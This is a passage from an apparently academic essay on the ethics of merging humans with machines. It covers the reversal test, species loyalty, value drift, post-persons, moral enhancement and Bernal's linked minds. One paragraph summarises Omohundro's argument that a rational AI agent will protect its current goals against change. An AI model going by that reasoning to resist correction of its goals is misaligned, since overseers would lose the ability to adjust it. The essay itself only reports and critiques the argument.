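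A second version, the double reversal test, takes all these considerations into account. In it, a poison enters the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Doctors offer a permanent gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage, and most people would agree to take it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than they were before the poisoning. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if the higher intelligence is good at that point, it would also have been good to take the therapy without any poisoning.

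This is a strong argument against anyone who opposes even a small rise in intelligence. Agar does not oppose small rises, though, and the test is weakest on the large changes he and Bostrom disagree about. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that it is less conclusive about very large changes, because a wide range of intelligence levels is more likely to contain an optimum. In another footnote they imagine a series of poisonings and therapies that ends with people far more intelligent than today's, and ask where anyone should have stopped. It is hard to name a point, just as it was hard to say which operation killed Dave. Even so, the people approving the last steps would have very different minds from those who approved the first.

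Some kinds of merging are also hard to treat as a change in one quantity. Uploading would change a person's body, lifespan and relationships all at once, and it has no obvious opposite. Where there is an opposite, critics may welcome it. Someone who opposes greater reliance on AI advice may well think people should rely on their phones less than they do now. Bostrom and Ord accept that Michael Sandel, an American political philosopher who opposes genetic enhancement, may pass their test in this way, because he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they already have.

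### Agar's line between moderate and radical

In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar argues for species-relativism, the view that members of one species can rightly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. Blackford (2021) explains in *Destiny and Desire* that Agar's examples of radical enhancement are abilities that far exceed Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's athletic prowess or Jeanne Calment's lifespan of 122 years. Agar does not consider posthumans or chimpanzees inferior to humans, but he thinks that, given what he values, it would be wrong for him to become either.

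Agar distinguishes the external goods of an activity, which are its products, from its internal goods, which people can have only by taking part. Danaher (2014), in *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement*, illustrates this with chess, where prize money is an external good and the experience of planning a strategy is an internal one. Agar thinks people have other ways to get the external goods that radical enhancement would bring. This argument applies quite well to merging, since an AI outside the body could discover a cure for a disease without being put in anyone's head.

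Agar's argument about internal goods depends on what people can imagine doing. Danaher (2014), in *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement*, says we can "veridically engage" with an activity if we can imagine, more or less accurately, doing it ourselves. When Haile Gebrselassie ran the 2008 Berlin marathon in 2 hours, 3 minutes and 59 seconds, ordinary runners could imagine something of the experience. Agar expects much less interest in people with tiny robots in their blood who could sprint for 15 minutes and might need a 262-mile race to challenge them. A modest chess player can also follow Garry Kasparov's notes on his games, because Kasparov must once have played at that level, but nobody can think like Deep Blue, the computer that beat him in 1997 by examining 200 million positions a second.

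Danaher objects that this explains what interests us but does not show what is valuable. He also finds the enhanced marathon easy to imagine, since he can imagine running fast and running for a long time. The first objection seems to defeat the argument as it stands, because spectators' boredom is weak evidence of what the activity is like for the person doing it, and Agar accepts that people with superhuman abilities might find them thrilling.

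Blackford doubts that humans share enough values for species-relativism to be of much use. People everywhere care about their children and their own safety, but beyond that they differ widely. Any richer set of shared values may include frustration with human limits and need not include a wish to remain human. Blackford suggests that Agar should appeal instead to values he shares with his readers. Agar's best point would then be that many of the things people care about most depend on human-level abilities. For example, people care about Austen's novels because of what they learn from them about human beings, and a mind that found human beings simple might get little from the novels.

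Agar's line also has to hold when change is gradual. When Danaher asked why people could not become posthuman slowly, Agar replied that dementia is still bad when it comes on slowly. The comparison is a little unfair, because each stage of dementia makes a person worse off, while Agar thinks moderate enhancements are generally good. In *Weak transhumanism*, Brennan (2023) proposes that each generation make one more moderate enhancement, with some of the changes before birth or in infancy, so that nobody changes radically from their own starting point. This avoids the shock to the individual, but few people alive today would enjoy the benefits. People might also still stop reading Austen eventually, and nobody would be left who missed her.

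Blackford, who is much more sympathetic to radical enhancement than Agar, also recommends going through moderate enhancement first. People often make choices that will change their values, such as having a child, but they can watch other parents beforehand, whereas there are no radically enhanced people to watch yet. Blackford and Agar could therefore agree about the next few decades and still disagree about where enhancement should end.

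### Williams on loyalty to humanity

In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams defended giving humans special concern simply because they are human. Critics call this speciesism and compare it to racism. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) sets out Williams's reply, which begins with the claim that there is no cosmic point of view from which anything matters. Williams thinks that humans mattering more to us is enough to justify the special concern, even though they do not matter more to the universe.

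Critics usually base moral concern on properties such as rationality or the ability to feel, which some animals, aliens or machines might have too. Williams asks why those properties matter. If they matter because humans care about them, humans also care about one another as humans. If they are "simply better", critics have to explain why without assuming that the universe itself favors them. Some philosophers appeal to an ideal observer who feels everyone's suffering impartially. Williams thinks the experience would be so unbearable that the observer would want to annihilate the planet.

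Williams imagines wiser and better aliens who conclude that the universe would improve if they removed humanity's prejudices, or humanity itself. He thinks people could reasonably resist out of loyalty to their species, much as a cultural group might resist a more powerful group that wants to absorb it. He knows that such loyalties have often led to lies and violence, but does not think this makes every loyalty illegitimate.

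Julian Savulescu, an Oxford bioethicist, answers that a racist could use "he's white" just as Williams uses "it's a human being", as a reason that needs no further support. Williams had said that racists usually offer justifications, such as false claims about intelligence, while people who favour humans usually do not. Savulescu points out that this could have been different. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, and that a fact about us can be deep without being necessary. Savulescu is right, though, that the difference doesn't show which attitude is justified, since a racist who stopped offering justifications would still be wrong.

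Savulescu also denies that his side needs a cosmic point of view, since it can appeal to the badness of suffering. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* contain the related objection that people who side with animals are also judging from a human point of view. Williams could accept this, but it weakens his case, because if both sides judge as humans, the absence of a cosmic judge favours neither. His argument works best as a defence of our right to care about humanity, and Grau says it leaves open when that concern should count and how much.

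Loyalty to humanity is also a weaker argument against merging than the example of the aliens suggests. The aliens come from outside humanity, whereas the first posthumans might be our friends or grandchildren. Loyalty to a family or a country doesn't usually require its members to stay as they are, so someone loyal to humanity might refuse to let machines replace it and still be happy for humans to change themselves.

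### Cohen on keeping what already has value

The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) that people have reason to preserve a particular valuable thing that already exists, even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. On this view, a museum that destroyed a good painting to make room for a slightly better one would misunderstand what it means to value a painting. Cohen, a socialist, did not extend this argument to existing injustices.

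If Cohen is right, someone can fail the reversal test without being biased. They may believe that human nature is valuable and that a better replacement would not fully make up for its loss, without believing that human nature is already optimal. Bostrom and Ord's argument is strongest if people should always prefer the better outcome, which Cohen denies.

Cohen separated this attitude from affection for familiar things, such as an old pencil eraser he had used for decades and would not have wanted to replace. The distinction helps answer the suspicion that the human-centred outlook is only attachment to the familiar. People often want to save languages they cannot speak and animals they have never seen, because they think these are valuable and irreplaceable. They can think the same about human ways of living.

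But Cohen's principle doesn't rule out much merging. It allows a loss when the gain is large enough, and Bostrom thinks the gain would be enormous. Cancer and dementia are part of human life too, but they have no value to conserve. One person's merger also wouldn't destroy humanity, just as one family's emigration doesn't destroy a village. As Blackford recounts, the scientist J. D. Bernal predicted in 1929 that humanity might split, with one part developing a balanced human life and the other groping beyond it. Cohen's principle would count in favour of such a split over a future in which everyone merged, as long as those who stayed human could live securely.

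### Objections from dignity, gifts, authorship and equality

Leon Kass, an American bioethicist who chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council, argues that people should respect the particular nature they have been given. He says that turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him, and that turning him into more than a man might too. He also thinks deep repugnance can express wisdom that people cannot put into arguments. In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), Bostrom replies that nature's gifts include malaria, dementia and a capacity for cruelty, so people have to decide which to keep. Kass often cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a warning, but Bostrom points out that its rulers deliberately stunt their subjects' minds. Repugnance is a poor guide on its own, since many people once felt it towards interracial marriage, but it does give people a reason to look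 for a harm they have not yet identified.

In its report *Beyond Therapy*, which has a foreword by Kass, the council worries that a much longer life might be worth less to the person living it, but it does not want to shorten lives either. Bostrom and Ord say the council therefore owes an argument that the present maximum lifespan is about right. Cohen's principle might provide part of that argument.

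In *The Case against Perfection* (2004), Sandel objects to the wish for mastery. He thinks good parents are open to what they did not choose in a child, and that people who regard their talents partly as luck are readier to help those with fewer. If successful people could buy their abilities, they might see themselves as self-made and think they owe the unenhanced nothing. A supporter of enhancement can answer that medicine also replaces luck with control, and that a society could make enhancement available to everyone. Sandel accepts medicine because it restores health, but restoring health is hard to separate from enhancement when an implant gives a paralysed person an ability that healthy people lack. His worry about solidarity is stronger because it does not depend on that distinction.

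The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was concerned with who makes the choice. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he argued that children whose parents had designed their genes might not see their lives as wholly their own or themselves as their designers' equals, because they could not challenge their genes as they could their upbringing. Critics usually reply that nobody chooses their genes anyway. Habermas could answer that designed genes impose a parent's plans on the child, which chance does not. This objection largely doesn't apply to an adult who freely chooses an implant. It would apply fully to a world like Egan's, where nearly everyone grows up with a jewel already in their head. It might also apply to Brennan's proposal, which requires some enhancement before a child can consent.

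In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that equal rights rest on an essential human quality, which he calls Factor X, that remains when you take away differences in race, intelligence and so on. He fears that people who changed their own nature might claim greater rights than those left behind. He also thinks good and bad traits depend on each other, so that people who never felt jealousy might never feel love. Bostrom answers that societies have already extended equal status to people they once excluded, and could extend it again to cover both humans and posthumans, even if they do not share one nature.

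Bostrom's answer shows that equality would be possible, but not that it would be likely. Brennan summarises Agar's fear that beings with much greater abilities might treat humans as humans now treat animals, for example in medical experiments, and might even have a moral justification for it. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, adds that the world's poor would have no choice about enhancement, because many of them cannot get treatment even for malaria. Bostrom agrees that access should be wide, but treats this mainly as a reason to hurry, since about 150,000 people die every day without the chance to become posthuman.

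### Whether machine successors would be good enough

If greater abilities and better experiences are what matter, it is not obvious why humans should be the ones to have them. Bostrom imagines a case in which everyone alive is killed instantly and painlessly, then replaced with six billion similar new people. He says this would be plainly wrong, because "human beings are not disposable". He likewise thinks posthumans should come about by giving existing people the opportunity to change, not by replacing them.

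This protects individuals but not humanity as a kind. Suppose nobody was killed, but people stopped having children and conscious machines with excellent lives gradually took over. Bostrom's objection to involuntary death would not apply, and he says in the same essay that we may prefer future people to be posthuman if their lives would be more worthwhile. Lewis's theory does require the machines' lives to contain something that present people would value if they fully understood it. Machines that felt nothing would probably fail that test, but machines that loved, joked and made discoveries might pass, even if they had no human ancestors or memories.

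Some writers welcome such successors. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children" in his 1988 book of that name. Ted Chu goes further in *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (2014). He thinks humanity should create non-biological "cosmic beings" that will carry evolution forward across the universe, and that human happiness is worth pursuing only as a means to this. Blackford asks why anyone should accept that purpose. Chu does not believe in a God who gives commands, and if the goal does not serve anything people already value, it is hard to see what could oblige them to adopt it. Williams made much the same point against the ideal observer.

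Rubin (2009) argues that transhumanists' belief in diversity is consistent with human extinction, and finds something nihilistic in their willingness to support many ways of not being human over being human. The first claim seems right, as the case of the childless generation shows. The charge of nihilism fits Chu better than Bostrom, who wants existing people to benefit and would count their deaths as a serious loss. An enhancement-centred thinker can also have personal reasons to keep a human element, such as wanting grandchildren. But these reasons come from attachments of the kind that the human-centred outlook defends, rather than from valuing greater abilities.

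Defenders of the human-centred outlook must address whether refusing to create successors would wrong anyone. According to Bronstein, Agar distinguishes racism and sexism, which harm people who exist, from a "mere existential prejudice" against beings who are only possible. Someone who decides not to create a posthuman has not injured one. Once posthumans existed, however, the distinction would no longer excuse mistreating them, and Savulescu's claim that humans would have duties to them would be much harder to reject. Agar thinks people may reasonably prefer human children to posthuman ones, but if having posthuman children were the only way to avoid the apocalypse, he writes, "then I say go for it".

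## Arguments over whether merged people would keep human values

In *Cyborg morals, cyborg values, cyborg ethics* (2003), the British engineer Kevin Warwick warned that cyborgs might act against humanity's interests. Warwick has tried out a nerve implant in his own arm and would like to go much further. In *Transhumanism* (2016), he asked whether someone whose nervous system is part machine could still hold traditional human morals.

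Warwick says that a person wearing glasses is still an autonomous human being, even if the glasses contain a computer. He thinks joining a computer to the brain is different, because the person's thoughts then have a different foundation and their moral decisions no longer come from something purely human. If the computer is on a network, the person's autonomy is also at risk. He grants that people already rely heavily on digital technology and that things have mostly stayed the same.

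The argument about foundations is weaker than it sounds, because Dave's silicon circuits did the same work as his neurons and so would have led him to the same moral decisions. The network is a more serious worry, because whoever ran it might be able to change what a person wanted without asking.

### Whether morality depends on having a human body

Merging might also change people's values indirectly, by changing what they need. In *The Relation Between Human Ethics and Cyborg Ethics*, Gerdes draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued in *Dependent Rational Animals* that people need the virtues because they are vulnerable. Everyone begins life helpless, most people are ill or disabled at some point, and they rely on others to look after them without expecting an equal return. Gerdes thinks similar bodies help people reach a shared understanding of what is good, and that people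 may find it harder to live together once their bodies differ. *Cybernetic Posthumanism, Transhumanism and Ethics* quotes the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, who similarly rejects the idea that a person is a bodiless pattern of information.

Blake points out that most ethical theories tie right action to a creature's nature, since nobody expects a dog to act as a human should. Courage and loyalty might therefore be virtues in a human but not in a cyborg. Courage matters to beings that can be hurt. An upload with a dozen back-up copies could enter a burning building without courage, and might not understand why people admire firefighters.

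This argument is much stronger against uploading than against implants. A woman with a brain implant still eats, catches colds and grows old. Even uploads would depend on electricity, working hardware and the goodwill of whoever owned the computers, so they would have some reason to value trust and mutual help. People can also keep caring about a need they no longer have. Many who have never been in danger of starving give money for famine relief. But they have at least felt hungry, and it is less clear that someone would still understand hunger two hundred years after being uploaded.

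### Why people might protect their values

The main reason to expect merged people to keep human values is that people choose changes to get what they already want. A doctor who wants a memory implant to treat her patients better would refuse any implant that she expected to remove her concern for them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a general version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), claiming that a rational agent will usually protect its present goals because it uses them to judge any proposed change to them. An agent that loves books would not let anyone make it love burning them, since its future self would then destroy the things it now wants to keep.

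Omohundro was describing AI systems with precisely defined goals, whereas most people's values are vague and often conflict, and people sometimes want different ones. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses people who try to acquire values they do not yet have, such as a student who takes a music class hoping to come to love classical music. The student cannot fully explain why the music is worth loving, because that is what she hopes to learn. Omohundro also allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that might make itself vengeful so that its rivals would believe its threats.

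Even someone determined to protect their values has to notice when those values are at risk. The risk is obvious if a surgeon offers to remove all their concern for other people, but much harder to notice if that concern fades a little with each upgrade.

### Value drift by small steps

Scott Alexander's essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* gives a well-known example of value drift. Somebody offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. He refuses, because he does not want anyone to die. He then gets the same offer for a pill that would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity.

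Gandhi might reasonably plan to take five of these pills and then stop. But by the time he decides about the sixth, he will have only 95 per cent of his original reluctance to kill, and he will care slightly less about pacifism. If each version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5 per cent more murderous, he will eventually kill people, although the original Gandhi would never have agreed to it.

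Small losses can add up quickly, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a woman merges with machines in 20 steps, and each step preserves 95 per cent of what remains of her original commitments. She would keep about 77 per cent of them after five steps, 60 per cent after ten and 36 per cent after all 20, yet after each step she would differ only slightly from the person who agreed to it.

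The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each step preserved 99 per cent, she would finish with about 82 per cent. Real losses also might not be independent. If she loved her daughter so much that she checked every operation for its effect on that love, it could survive all 20. But if she stopped caring about honesty, she might lose several other commitments too.

Alexander says real cases resemble Gandhi's when each change also alters people's opinions about further changes. This helps identify the riskier kinds of merging. An implant that sharpens hearing probably has little effect on whether its owner wants the next one, but Theodore, who always accepts his AI adviser's advice, would presumably ask the adviser whether to upgrade it.

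Alexander's remedy is a "Schelling fence", a fairly arbitrary limit that a person commits to in advance. Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if Gandhi took more than five pills. The friend is well suited to enforcing the limit because they have taken no pills themselves. Someone planning a series of brain implants could similarly give an unenhanced sister the power to veto the next one.

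In a discussion of *Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking*, a commenter objects that such commitments reinforce the position people's old values favoured, not the values themselves, and that they hurt the later person without preventing the change in values. This is a good objection to a promise to keep acting as a pacifist, but a weak one to a limit on pills, because Gandhi's values stop changing once he stops taking them. Merging would probably involve both kinds of change, so a veto could stop the next operation but not the gradual effects of living with the last one.

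### Telling growth from loss

Moral progress can look just like value drift. A slave trader in 1700 would have been appalled by many of the values his descendants hold today, even if each generation changed its mind only a little. Yet hardly anyone now wants to return to the values they abandoned. If merged people came to care less about nationality and more about animals, some of today's critics might have to admit that the merged people were right.

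The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, writing for Reason, says that changing attitudes along a slippery slope may be part of a good learning process. For example, people who oppose a broad market in human organs might change their minds after seeing a limited market work well. He also describes a less rational process, in which people favour whichever option looks moderate. Once a small step becomes law, a proposal that used to seem extreme can seem moderate, even if nobody has learned anything about its merits. Researchers have found the same preference for the middle option in mock juries.

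A possible test is whether people would still have changed their minds if the facts had been different. Those who came to support a broad organ market after a limited trial went well would have stayed opposed if it had gone badly. The woman who loved long dinners with her sister found them boring after merging. If the implant would have made them boring however interesting her sister was, she has not learned anything about the dinners. But she may have learned something if she now notices that her sister has been cruel to her for years.

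Her approval after the operation is weaker evidence, because the operation may have caused it. Gandhi would approve of himself at the end too. But a physical cause does not make approval worthless. A bad-tempered man who starts sleeping properly may become kinder and be glad of it, although no argument persuaded him. It would help to know whether the woman can still explain what she used to enjoy, and whether she wants her old tastes back when the device is off. New values that happened to suit the company that made the device would also be suspicious.

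None of this would convince someone who thinks there are no moral facts to learn. For them, growth may mean change that a person would endorse after careful thought, and whether they would endorse it could depend on whether they did that thinking before or after the change.

Designers may also steer the drift. In *Re-Designing Humankind*, Cerqui and Warwick (2008) argue that engineers build assumptions about what people ought to be into their devices, often without noticing. They think the main value behind current technology is quick access to information. They also say that researchers disagree about whether emotions are essential to being human, but that both sides expect people to become more rational. If they are right, merged people might keep the values that help them process information and gradually lose some of those that make them fond of one another, without anyone deciding that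 this would be an improvement.

### Choosing a life that one cannot imagine

It may be even harder to distinguish growth from loss before the change has happened. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the American philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they care about most. In one of her examples, you have a single chance to become a vampire, and you can never change back. Your friends have all done it and love it, but they tell you that no human can understand what it is like.

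On the usual account of rational choice, you should estimate how good each outcome would be for you and how likely it is. Paul thinks you cannot do this when deciding whether to become a vampire, because you have no idea how good it would be to live as one. The enthusiasm of friends who are already vampires does not settle the question, since the change may have altered what they enjoy. Paul believes people face this problem in real life when they decide whether to have their first child. She proposes asking instead whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become.

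Paul's critics reply that people can use evidence about others. A patient can choose an operation for its high success rate without being able to imagine the recovery. Paul worries that people who made their most personal choices this way would leave out their own point of view. Even if she is wrong about that, a survey of merged people would have the same weakness as the vampires' advice, because they would be judging their satisfaction by their new standards.

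People can also judge a life without knowing how it feels. For example, you could refuse to become a vampire because vampires drink people's blood. Relatives and neighbours could likewise see whether the first people to merge still kept their promises and visited their parents. Paul's argument is therefore stronger about whether someone would enjoy merging than about whether they would go on treating other people well.

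### How merged people might treat everyone else

Warwick also asks whether merged people would regard humans as humans now regard cows or chimpanzees. He told Boran in an interview in *Where man and machine will meet* that there was no point in expecting merged people to do a deal with humans and be nice to them, and asked, "why should augmented humans listen to what humans have to say?"

Cerqui and Warwick turn the comparison into a thought experiment. They ask the reader to imagine belonging to a new breed of cyborgs or intelligent machines. In this scenario, many humans remain. They resent losing their position and are trying to destroy every member of the new breed, so it would be dangerous to give them any power. Cerqui and Warwick then point out that humans shoot apes, cage them and destroy their habitats, and would be embarrassed to have an orangutan as prime minister. They conclude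 that the new breed would want to dominate humans.

This makes Warwick want to become a cyborg so that he will not be left behind. Cerqui, an anthropologist, concludes instead that humans should preserve themselves as a species, and denies that evolution is forcing the change on them.

The thought experiment partly assumes its conclusion, because anyone might want to control a group that was trying to kill them, however intelligent its members were. Apes are also only one of several possible comparisons. Adults are far more capable than small children or people with advanced dementia, and most treat them with care. Merged people would have unenhanced parents and old friends, could talk to them, and might have made promises to them. Still, people who love their relatives have often been cruel to strangers, so relying on such affection would be unwise.

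The comparison with how humans treat animals also suggests that unenhanced people could suffer because merged people had kept human values. Most people who eat meat or support experiments on animals do not think they are betraying their values, because they think animals count for less. Merged people could apply the same principles to unenhanced humans.

### Whether anyone could count for more than a person

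Whether merged people would be right to do so depends on moral status, which is how much a being counts in its own right compared with other beings. The American philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that enhancement could raise anyone's status above that of a person. He thinks people have their status because they can reason about what to do and hold one another accountable, and that everyone who meets this threshold has the same status. Some people reason better than others, but nobody concludes that they have stronger rights. On this view, a posthuman who reasoned far better than any human would still be a person, with the same status as everyone else.

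Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, disagrees. He calls beings with a higher moral status "post-persons" and everyone else "mere persons". He points out that above a strong threshold, no improvement raises moral status, while above a weak one, moderate improvements don't but large ones could. A language school with a weak threshold may put students with rather different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class, yet move someone much better into the advanced class. Equality among present people is compatible with either kind of threshold, because their abilities all fall within the human range.

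Buchanan also considers persons inviolable, which seems to leave no room for a higher status. Agar borrows a reply from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who thinks inviolability has degrees. It may be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power plant if nothing else will stop the reactor from destroying a town. It might be wrong to sacrifice a post-person even to save a town of mere persons.

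Agar admits that nobody can describe the quality that would give a being a higher moral status than persons. He says this is expected if the quality is a kind of reasoning, because anyone who properly understood it could do it and would already be a post-person. He thinks people should therefore defer to sincere beings with much better minds, as a student defers to a better mathematician. Philosophers already recognise three levels of moral status: rocks (which have none), animals that can feel, and persons. Since practical reasoning can apparently improve without limit, Agar thinks there is probably at least one more level, and he predicts that those beings would recognise it.

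This argument is fairly weak. It generalises from three levels of moral status, and each step up involved a new kind of ability, first to feel and then to answer for one's actions. More of the same ability may not raise moral status again. Deferring to post-persons is also riskier here than in mathematics, since they would gain from a verdict in their own favour. Agar himself rejects an enhanced judge's authority over whether he should love Jane Austen, though he could reply that moral status, unlike the value of a novel, does not vary with the judge's species.

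But Buchanan's position also has a difficulty. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* argues that people who base moral status on respect for persons are committed to giving radically enhanced people a higher status. If greater abilities put humans above sheep, it is hard to explain why much greater abilities could never put anyone above humans. One response is that all beings that can feel have the same status, although some have more to lose. Enhanced people would then not rank above unenhanced people, but humans could no longer claim to rank above other animals.

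### Whether it would be wrong to create post-persons

In his main objection to creating post-persons, Agar assumes that they would treat everyone exactly as morality requires, and argues that this could still be terrible for mere persons.

Agar distinguishes a supreme emergency, in which it may be right to sacrifice a few people to save many others, from a supreme opportunity, in which the sacrifice would bring a great benefit instead of preventing a disaster. Most people think it would be wrong to kill a person for medical research, however useful, but many accept lethal experiments on monkeys. Agar suspects that people are protected only because nothing ranks above them. Post-persons, who would have a higher moral status, might be entitled to experiment on mere persons, whose close relation to them would make them ideal subjects. Mere persons could not expect much in return, just as monkeys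 have helped researchers to study Parkinson's disease but doctors would not treat a monkey before a human patient. Since nobody has a duty to create post-persons, Agar concludes that people should not risk doing so.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, finds a flaw in the comparison with monkeys. Humans often mistreat animals, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat anyone. The right comparison is with a world where humans treated animals only in justified ways. Humans might then owe animals a great deal of compensation, and it is not obvious that the animals would be worse off than in a world without humans. This is a strong reply, because Agar bases his prediction about mere persons on how animals fare now.

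Douglas also argues that creating post-persons could be right even if mere persons lost overall. He imagines a godlike observer looking at a world with animals but no people. Adding people would make the animals' lives worse, but many of the people would have rich and fulfilling lives, and it is not clear that adding them would be wrong. Post-persons might have even better lives. If they had once been mere persons and had survived the change, they would have gained too. In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (2013), he adds that enhancement need not worsen the overall distribution of immunity to harm. In *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013), Ingmar Persson says that Agar's argument is biased in favour of mere persons.

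The observer is not one of the animals, though, whereas people who create post-persons would impose the risk on themselves and their neighbours, many of whom might refuse. It is also doubtful that good new lives can make up for harm to those who already exist. Few people would let a couple harm their first child to have a second with a happier life.

Unenhanced people could lose their political say even if their moral status stayed the same. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* points out that people usually accept adults running political systems that children cannot take part in and some cognitively disabled adults cannot understand. Superenhanced people might claim a similar right to set up institutions too complicated for ordinary humans. The comparison is troubling because they could do this without cruelty, sincerely believing that the new institutions work better.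 But most children eventually get the vote, while people who refused enhancement might be shut out for life.

Gerdes considers whether the philosopher John Rawls's method could produce fair rules for such a society. Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would occupy. Someone who might turn out to be unenhanced would have a strong reason to protect the unenhanced. However, the choosers would need some idea of what life was like for each group, which would be harder to form as the groups became less alike.

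### Enhancing morality itself

Some of these dangers would be smaller if technology could make people kinder and fairer as well as cleverer. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) want researchers to look for genetic and other biological ways of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice. They think both have a biological basis, partly because identical twins tend to be alike in their sense of justice.

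Persson and Savulescu consider moral enhancement urgent because it is easier to do harm than good. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. Human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools, and people still tend to care much more about insiders than outsiders. More and more people are also gaining the power to cause a global disaster. Cognitive enhancement could make this worse by speeding up the invention of weapons, so Persson and Savulescu want moral enhancement to accompany it.

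The British philosopher John Harris objects that people are free partly because there is a gap between knowing what is good and doing it, so a treatment that closed the gap would remove the freedom to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu answer that a morally enhanced person would act for the same reasons as someone who is already good, and nobody thinks good people are less free because they could not bring themselves to commit murder. They add that if causes do not fully determine our choices, no treatment could fully control them. This is a good defence of people who choose the treatment for themselves, but a much weaker defence of a government that gives it to everyone. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), Harris still asks whether something that denied people the chance to choose to be good could count as moral enhancement at all.

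Harris also thinks that education and greater intelligence would be enough. Persson and Savulescu reply that people often know what is right and still fail to do it. They have a point, but whether stronger motives help depends on the beliefs that guide them. A treatment that made a fanatic more determined to do what he considered right could be a disaster.

Moral enhancement could also change human values in ways that many people would regret. Harris warns that it might weaken family ties. Persson and Savulescu do not consider this a loss where those ties lead to nepotism and other unfairness. People with a human-centred outlook may ask where the weakening would stop. A mother who cared no more for her own children than for anyone else's would be impartial, but would have lost an attachment most people regard as central to a human life.

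In *Moral Enhancement*, Douglas describes moral enhancement as giving people better motives, and argues that the usual complaint about enhancement, that it harms everyone else, is much less persuasive against this kind. *Moral Enhancement and Those Left Behind* replies that it would raise the standards by which people praise and blame one another, so someone who is kind by today's standards might then seem selfish. This would be a real harm to the unenhanced, even if they had kinder neighbours, though a much milder one than being experimented on by post-persons.

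Persson and Savulescu admit that moral enhancement techniques are not imminent and may arrive too late. Cognitive enhancement could easily come first, and then people whose minds had already changed would decide what counted as a moral improvement.

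## Arguments about linked minds and a Borg-like society

When one person's values change after merging with a machine, friends and neighbours can notice and object. If many people linked their minds, their values might all change together, and perhaps nobody would have a separate point of view from which to object. The Borg of *Star Trek* embody this fear, but the idea of linked minds predates the Borg, and an early advocate found it thrilling.

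### Bernal's compound minds

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), Bernal imagined people who would live in ordinary bodies for 60 to 120 years, with plenty of time for dancing, poetry and love. Surgeons would then move each person's brain into a rigid cylinder, supply it with blood and connect its nerves to instruments. Bernal reasoned that if surgeons could connect a nerve to an electrical device, they could also connect it to a cell in another person's brain, by wire or by radio. People would at first use these links to exchange thoughts more efficiently. Later they would leave the links on for longer and longer, until several brains worked as one organism.

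He expected this to overcome both mortality and isolation. A brain in a cylinder would still die after 300 or perhaps 1,000 years, but a compound mind could live forever by replacing its members, who would pass their memories and feelings on to the group before they died. People would also be less isolated because they could feel one another's emotions directly.

Bernal thought that the members would keep some individuality, since the cells within each brain would be more densely connected to one another than to cells in other brains. This usefully treats individuality as a matter of degree. It also suggests that people would become less individual as engineers added connections between brains, and Bernal describes nothing that would stop the engineers from doing so.

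The members would not be equal either. Some would keep the others working, some would specialise in sensing, and a hierarchy of minds would develop. Bernal predicted that each member would feel more devoted to the whole than the most fanatical follower of a religious sect. A mind at the bottom of the hierarchy might therefore be perfectly content, but its contentment would be poor evidence that the arrangement was fair.

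### What makes the Borg frightening

The Borg force others to join them, keep expanding, make their members alike, dissolve the individual and let nobody leave. A society of linked minds could have some of these features without the rest.

Force is the easiest feature of the Borg to leave out. Danaher and Petersen's *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (2020) asks readers to imagine that a collective like the Borg visits Earth tomorrow but lets each person choose whether to join. Many people would still refuse, but the collective would not be attacking them.

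Expansion has more to do with power and scarcity than with linking minds. Bernal thought mechanical bodies would suit space travel because a mechanised person would need less oxygen and food. He also described two disturbing possibilities for people without them. In the first, there would not be enough room for both kinds of people, and the "better organized beings" would have to reduce the numbers of the others in self-defence. In the second, the mechanised people might move into space and leave Earth as a "human zoo", managed so cleverly that its inhabitants would not realise they were there for observation and experiment.

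A linked couple would have no obvious reason to conquer anyone. But Bernal's compound mind would need new members to replace those who died, and a group that solved problems better as it grew would have a reason to recruit. So even a peaceful hivemind might care a great deal about whether its neighbours' children joined.

Bernal expected minds to specialise, and a group whose members all knew the same things would gain little by pooling their knowledge. But members could have very different jobs and still share every aim, as the Borg seem to. Aims would be more likely to stay varied if there were many small hiveminds instead of one large one. Danaher and Petersen count any union of two or more people as a hivemind society, so their definition includes a world of linked couples who disagreed about politics and religion, which would be very unlike the Borg.

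That leaves the loss of the individual and the lack of any way out. Both depend on how close the link is.

### Whether we are already Borg

Some writers think it is too late to worry about becoming Borg. In 1997 *Wired* magazine declared that "We are (already) Borg", and *We Are Borg* (Gunkel, 2000) defends a version of the claim. It cites an estimate that about 10 per cent of Americans were literally cyborgs, including people with pacemakers or artificial limbs. Many more were cyborgs metaphorically, such as typists working in a loop with a screen.

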